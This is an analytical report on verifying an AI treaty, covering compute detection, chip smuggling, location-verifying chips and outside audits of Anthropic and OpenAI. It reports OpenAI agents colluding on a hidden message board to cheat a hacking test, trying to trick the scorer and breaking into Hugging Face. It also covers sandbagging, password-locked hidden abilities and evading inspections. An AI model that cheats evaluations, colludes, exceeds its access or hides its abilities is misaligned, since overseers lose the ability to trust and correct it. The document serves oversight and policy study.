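A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia shows how much warning satellite images can give. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. By August 2026, three buildings held chips with the estimated computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Analysts could tell that the cooling fans were turning because moving blades leave coloured smears in the images.

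Huawei was not hiding this site, and construction began with an official ceremony. Even when a site is in plain view, its purpose can be unclear. Epoch AI puts another site in the same region at 123,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips "possibly" belong to the Chinese company ByteDance.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. This is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Governments also have spies and better satellites. But most owners of the missing compute were probably not trying to hide it, so anyone who was should be harder to find.

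The secret project could go undetected because this method has known gaps. Epoch AI says it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Information about China is more limited, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Infrared cameras can detect heat, but other large computing centres and factories produce heat too.

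Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat might also train a model across several sites with as few as 5,000 chips each. Seven such sites, each drawing around 8 to 11 megawatts, would be enough for the run above. Scher and Thiergart therefore trust tracking chips more than searching for secret buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise recommends satellites as one method among several.

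### What smugglers got past the export controls

The American export controls are a natural experiment in tracking chips, and smugglers got many chips past them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and twenty times what the secret project needs. A CNAS study (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

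Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. The first method added up publicly alleged cases, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, close enough to give some reassurance about the total. However, the first method assumes that about 25 per cent of diverted chips come to light, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The smuggling figures therefore do not measure the detection rate, which is what treaty negotiators would most like to know.

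The largest prosecution concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that the employees sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifies $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. Charges came in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also reports. American officials had stopped some shipments to the front company well before then, so they had suspicions before the public did. A much smaller case, involving the company Hao Global and 1,776 H100 chips, ended in a plea deal.

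Simple stocktaking also revealed a possible leak. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not have gone to China, since Epoch AI's estimate of how many did starts at zero. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and that the company says it complies with export controls.

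Customs records can also show signs of smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Both governments could compare such records every month if they wanted to find diverted chips.

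### Chips that report where they are

A chip can also help to prove its own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, could not answer a server there in less than 25 milliseconds, and smugglers could only make the reply slower.

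Engineers have demonstrated this method of checking a chip's location on H100s. Its main weakness is the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in China. The method also can't locate a chip that stays offline, though inspectors would know from the missing response which owner to question.

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, it passed the last committee stage needed for inclusion in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it was not yet law. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, so the law would not necessarily show where each chip is.

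The American chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, had called the requirements "potentially unfeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate chips for government audits. This is strong evidence that chips can be tracked when their owners cooperate, but not that tracking would work against a government trying to deceive it.

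Tracking would not disable a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips should need a licence to operate. The Senate has also passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines in smuggling cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### What an embargo can teach about a treaty

Chips might be easier to track under a mutual agreement than the smuggling record suggests. China never accepted the American controls. Selling smuggled chips is legal there, and buyers can use them openly. Under a treaty, China would have promised to declare its chips, and anyone who kept an unregistered one would have to hide it, along with its electricity use and cooling, for as long as it was in use.

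But smugglers are easier to catch than a government would be. Dealers had to find customers, so journalists could contact them and ask about prices. A state diverting chips from its own factories would not need to advertise or send anything across a border, which would remove much of the evidence behind the smuggling estimates.

A state could also leave chips out of its first declaration. China might do this simply to protect the suppliers who had smuggled them in. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for any chips declared by a certain date, but outsiders would still struggle to check the total. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst estimated 2.7 million H100-equivalents from supply, and another estimated 2.8 million from demand. They did not share their figures until both had finished. Even if 2.7 million were right, leaving out 5 per cent would hide 135,000 H100-equivalents,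 enough to complete the forbidden run in three weeks.

### How quickly a fixed limit wears out

The main objection to compute limits is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run would need a ninth of the original compute after two years. The table shows how many H100-equivalents a 90-day project would need.

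| Compute needed at the start | Chips at the start | After two years, if efficiency doubles each year | After two years, if it triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins | 320 | 80 | 36 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 8,000 | 3,600 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run | 161,000 | 40,000 | 18,000 |

The rates of progress in the table are assumptions. Epoch AI has found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. Those figures partly reflect cheaper chips, so they cannot replace the rates in the table, but they show how much progress can vary between capabilities. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year. This does not change the table, which counts H100-equivalents, but it reduces the number of machines a cheat must hide.

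A halt on large training runs might slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A secret project could therefore need more than twice as many chips as the table shows if it had to do its own experiments rather than copy a known method.

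Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit on a schedule. At a threefold annual gain, a limit starting at 10²⁶ would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over four years to block the same models. The exemption for small clusters would have to shrink too. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a 10²⁴ run at the speed assumed here, but after 2.7 years of such progress they could get the same result in 90 days.

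Each reduction in the limit would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection, and there would be pressure to raise it instead. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As the largest training runs have grown, that threshold has covered more models, and Ansari cites researchers who want to raise it to 10²⁶. A treaty would therefore be safer if it set the schedule of reductions in advance.

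Spreading the work over many sites is less of a problem if every chip is registered, because the chips count towards the limit wherever they are. The growth of inference is a harder problem, because a training run could be hidden among chips that serve users. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it split its compute that year about evenly between research and serving users. One per cent of its chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under six months. Those chips would be registered and in known buildings, so detecting the run would depend on checks inside the data centre.

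Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it work for longer or running more copies of it. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold. A cap on training would not limit this growth. Governments could limit the total number of chips or inspect how companies use them, but either would restrict much more civilian work than a training cap would.

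A cheat could also start from a model that anyone can download and train it further. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that such models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities (*Data Insights*). The MIRI draft would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP, an amount of computation that 32 H100s could complete in 90 days.

A training cap would still limit the capability of models released for download later. If nobody trained a model above the cap, downloadable models might catch up with the best closed ones within months, but would then face the same limit. An agreement would also have to stop companies from publishing the closed models they already had. The longer states waited to sign, the more capable the models already in circulation would be.

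The MIRI draft's ban on research into more efficient training could stop large experiments and open publication, and so keep new methods from reaching every developer. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few dozen researchers working in secret on a small cluster, which would not show up in satellite images. They would have to rely on informants and on finding the chips.

### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

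A state would probably struggle to hide a new campus with 100,000 or more H100-equivalents. The campus would need well over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that even the fastest large sites take up to about two years to build, so intelligence agencies would have many chances to notice it before the first training run. This conclusion is less certain for a converted factory or an underground site, because the public record consists mostly of data centres whose owners did not try to disguise them.

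Without a register of chips, a state could plausibly hide 32,000 H100-equivalents across several existing buildings for about a year. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved more than four times that much computing power, and around ten months passed between the shipments in the indictment and the public charges. A 90-day training run could finish well within that time, and finding the chips afterwards might be too late because the model would already exist.

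Factory inspections and a chip register would make it much harder to divert large numbers of new chips. The greater danger would be chips that a state had never declared. A few thousand H100-equivalents would draw under 10 megawatts and might stay hidden for several years, unless someone involved reported them. At the start of an agreement, such a cluster would need more than two years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run started two years later could get the same result in about 90 days.

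The MIRI draft's stricter limit would be much easier to exceed in secret. When the ban took effect, 320 H100-equivalents drawing less than one megawatt could exceed it in 90 days. Satellites would almost certainly miss them, so the ban would depend on chip records and informants from its first day.

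## Outside audits of AI developers as a test of capability limits

Satellites can locate a data centre and power meters can show that its chips are busy, but neither can measure what a finished model can do. If states limited capabilities instead of compute, inspectors would have to examine the models themselves. No state is known to have let a rival do this. The closest precedent is the access that AI companies have given to outside evaluators, above all METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2026, METR carried out two investigations inside leading American companies that can serve as trial inspections, though conditions were much friendlier than they would be under a treaty.

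### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A capability limit might well cover AI that speeds up the development of better AI. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal figures on training and compute, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future models. They also interviewed employees.

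METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though it called that number very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

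The access gave METR information that outsiders did not have. Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR calculated 1.9 on the same company index because it could include unreleased Anthropic models. METR also read the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. It found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

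Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, in a statement reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

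This is Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off, and it arose even though both parties wanted the assessment. The trade-off may be worse here than in nuclear inspections. An inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to make it, but an auditor who sees how AI has sped up a developer's research learns much of how to do the same.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating how the agents had behaved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

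Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours, the agents had a general method for producing the answers. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for cheating, so they tried to learn how it worked to trick it. This was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 took part.

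OpenAI redacted little that mattered to the conclusions, but it restricted the investigation in advance. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using such message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. The investigators also could not run the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. An arms inspector under similar restrictions could report accurately on the period examined but miss violations outside it.

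The investigators also relied on OpenAI's models, using about $400,000 worth at list prices to analyse the transcripts because they had too little time to read everything. The model they used most had played a minor part in the incident. One of the analyses failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading description. The investigators found no evidence that this was intentional, but it points to a risk in proposals to have AI systems carry out inspections in a sealed room.

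### Government tests on unpublished terms

The US government also tests models, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its evaluators may receive versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. But Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided to share the details of its later testing framework only with selected companies. Other governments therefore cannot tell what passing a test means or what happens when a developer objects to a request.

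### Where the line would be

If a treaty banned any AI system that more than doubled the speed of AI development, METR's central estimate would put Anthropic exactly at the limit. If the treaty counted only the 80 per cent of the increase that came from AI, the speed-up would be 1.8 times and Anthropic would comply. At the two ends of METR's range, that figure would be about 1.2 or 2.6. METR also warned that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was a fifth slower than normal, the total speed-up over the normal pace would be 1.6 times rather than 2.

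The choice of measure matters even more. In informal polls, employees said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too few participants and badly framed questions.

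Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had apparently been crossed already. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The difference may not matter much for a company's safety policy, since the same precautions apply, but under a treaty it could decide whether a state was already in violation.

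Limits on narrower abilities would be easier to write. Negotiators could agree, for example, to prohibit any model that can break into a specified set of protected computers without help. But a developer who knew the test could train a model to fail it, and a secret test would invite accusations that the verifier had made it too strict. Tests also become less useful as models improve, and METR itself describes the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

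### What a test can miss

A model may score low on a task it is able to do. It may recognise the test and hold back, or its developer may have trained it to hold back. More realistic tests are harder to recognise. In one set of trials, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did little better than guess when asked to tell simulated coding work from real use. Later models may be better at telling them apart. Making a test realistic also requires knowing what real use looks like, and companies guard their customers' data.

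Further training can bring out an ability that ordinary questions do not reveal. In 2024 Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. A verifier who is allowed to train the model could use this method to uncover hidden abilities, but an owner could also use it to restore them after passing the test. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone will be able to prove that a test has brought out everything a sufficiently advanced system can do.

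Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities, since a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that evaluators test hacking ability with reduced safeguards so that they can measure it accurately. If rival states inspected each other's models this way, each would have to let the other's inspectors use a working cyber weapon.

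The most capable systems may never reach the public. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, apparently including two during METR's assessment. At OpenAI, an internal model accounted for about 95 per cent of the activity in the Hugging Face incident. Inspectors who examined only commercial products would have missed all of these models.

Even a good test of the right model may miss what many copies can do together. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found the credentials and designed a way in, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. Testing a single agent would not have shown this. A capability limit would therefore need to specify how many copies the inspectors may run, for how long and with which tools.

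### Proving that it is the right model

A state could pass every test by presenting a weaker model than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat ensuring that an evaluation is authentic as a separate problem from designing a good one. The verifier must know that the tested model is the one in use, and neither side should learn the other's secrets, including the model's weights and the test questions. They describe several ways to meet both requirements.

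| Method | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports its own results | Very little by itself | The developer can lie |
| Inspectors watch the tests | That the tests took place | Inspectors may see secrets, or the wrong model |
| A verifier repeats some tests in a neutral data centre | That the reported results are genuine | The developer may deliver a different model |
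| A verifier tests the public service again | That the released model performs like the tested one | Misses systems used only internally |
| Secure chips compare hashes of the weights and code | That the same model ran in the test and in use | A state may be able to break the chips' security |
| Spies and analysts look for effects in the outside world | That a far more capable model is in use | AI research and cyber operations leave few visible signs |

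The hash comparison gives the most direct proof that nobody has swapped the model after the test. A protected area of the chip would run only code that both sides had approved, hash the model during the test, and sign the result. Chips in ordinary use would do the same, and the hashes should match. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought the method might take one to four years to develop. Nvidia's version then worked on only one H100 at a time, too few for a leading model.

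Any update to a model changes its hash, so a strict rule would require a new test after every update. Developers have often altered models between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of each change, which could show that a released model differs only slightly from the tested one. The parties would still have to agree on how much change counts as slight, because a little training can bring out a hidden ability.

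These checks confirm the identity of the models inspectors know about but do not rule out the existence of others, so a nationwide ban would still require inspectors to find the chips.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows its stated practices, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

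Anthropic announced the first arrangement of this kind on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. This arrangement is separate from the eleven-week assessment.

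The terms for outside evaluators have improved quickly. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it needed approval from the company's communications and legal team before publishing. But Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model designs from evaluators. It withholds the designs because evaluators may also work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

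Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR is there by invitation and lacks the legal powers that back bank examiners. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it uses free access to the companies' models, and the companies choose who evaluates them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, a voluntary White House accord commits its signatories to using an independent outside auditor but doesn't name a common auditor or a method. The kind of legislation Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* could legally require companies to give evaluators access.

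Resident evaluators seem better suited to checking what a company does than to measuring what its models can do. For example, Amodei says Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but someone with access to the training records and the staff could probably confirm it in a day.

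### China's powers over its own developers

China already has a legal basis for inspecting AI developers in its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 19 requires companies to cooperate with official inspections and explain the source, size and types of their training data, their rules for labelling it, and how their algorithms work. They must also provide necessary technical and data support. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

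Officials use these rules largely to control content. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Sampling works well for finding forbidden text, but a model's ability to design weapons or speed up AI research may not be traceable to any particular item of training data. The measures also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, which leaves out models used only internally.

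These powers would still make it easier for Beijing to carry out an agreement, because its officials could demand much of the necessary information without a new law. But they would not reassure Washington, which would be relying on reports from the government whose compliance was in question. The United States would at first have more trouble collecting the information, because its access to American laboratories rests largely on voluntary agreements.

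### When the inspector works for a rival

Anthropic hides its model designs from METR because METR's evaluators might work for a competitor, and an inspector from a rival government certainly would. Anthropic did let METR see the evidence METR needed for its conclusions, then redacted it for the public. Redaction would not protect a training method from a rival state, because the Chinese or American inspector would already have seen it. The inspected state would have to withhold the evidence from the inspector, and METR could not have reached its conclusions without that evidence.

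Both companies also helped their evaluators. Anthropic provided data and interviews, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when the data proved insufficient. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR said its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. A state hiding a violation could prepare false records, coach its staff and move the forbidden model elsewhere before the inspectors arrived.

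A neutral inspectorate could see everything and tell governments only whether each state had complied, as Coe and Vaynman suggest. METR's assessment of Anthropic was close to this, since the public received a conclusion without most of the evidence. It shows that such an arrangement can work when people trust the inspector, but also that the inspector's job would be hard. METR said that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. A government accused of cheating on the basis of such evidence would demand to see it. Under New START, the host country could cover its warheads to hide their design while inspectors counted them, but there is not yet an equivalent way to protect secrets while verifying a judgement about what a model can do.

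### Capability limits and compute limits compared

| | Limit on compute | Limit on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A number of FLOP or chips, with some room for dispute over how to count | A test result or description that experts may interpret differently |
| Ease of checking | Inspectors can count declared chips now; confirming what the chips did needs further research | Needs access to models, training records and staff; a low score proves little |
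| Closeness to the danger | Indirect, and weaker as algorithms improve | Direct, if the test measures the right ability |

Compute limits are better on the first two counts, but the Anthropic assessment shows how much the third can matter. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A verifier who tracked only compute growth would have noticed nothing unusual while the pace of progress doubled. A fixed cap would still have limited the size of each training run, but it would not have stopped AI from making those runs more productive.

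A limit on conduct is more direct than a compute cap and easier to check than a capability limit. For example, a rule might forbid a developer to use a new model for AI research until 60 days after its training ended. Inspectors would need to check records of when training finished and how the developer used the model afterwards, but they would not need to measure the model's hidden abilities. They would still need access to some of the developer's most sensitive logs, and the developer could evade the rule by running an undeclared copy on unmonitored chips.
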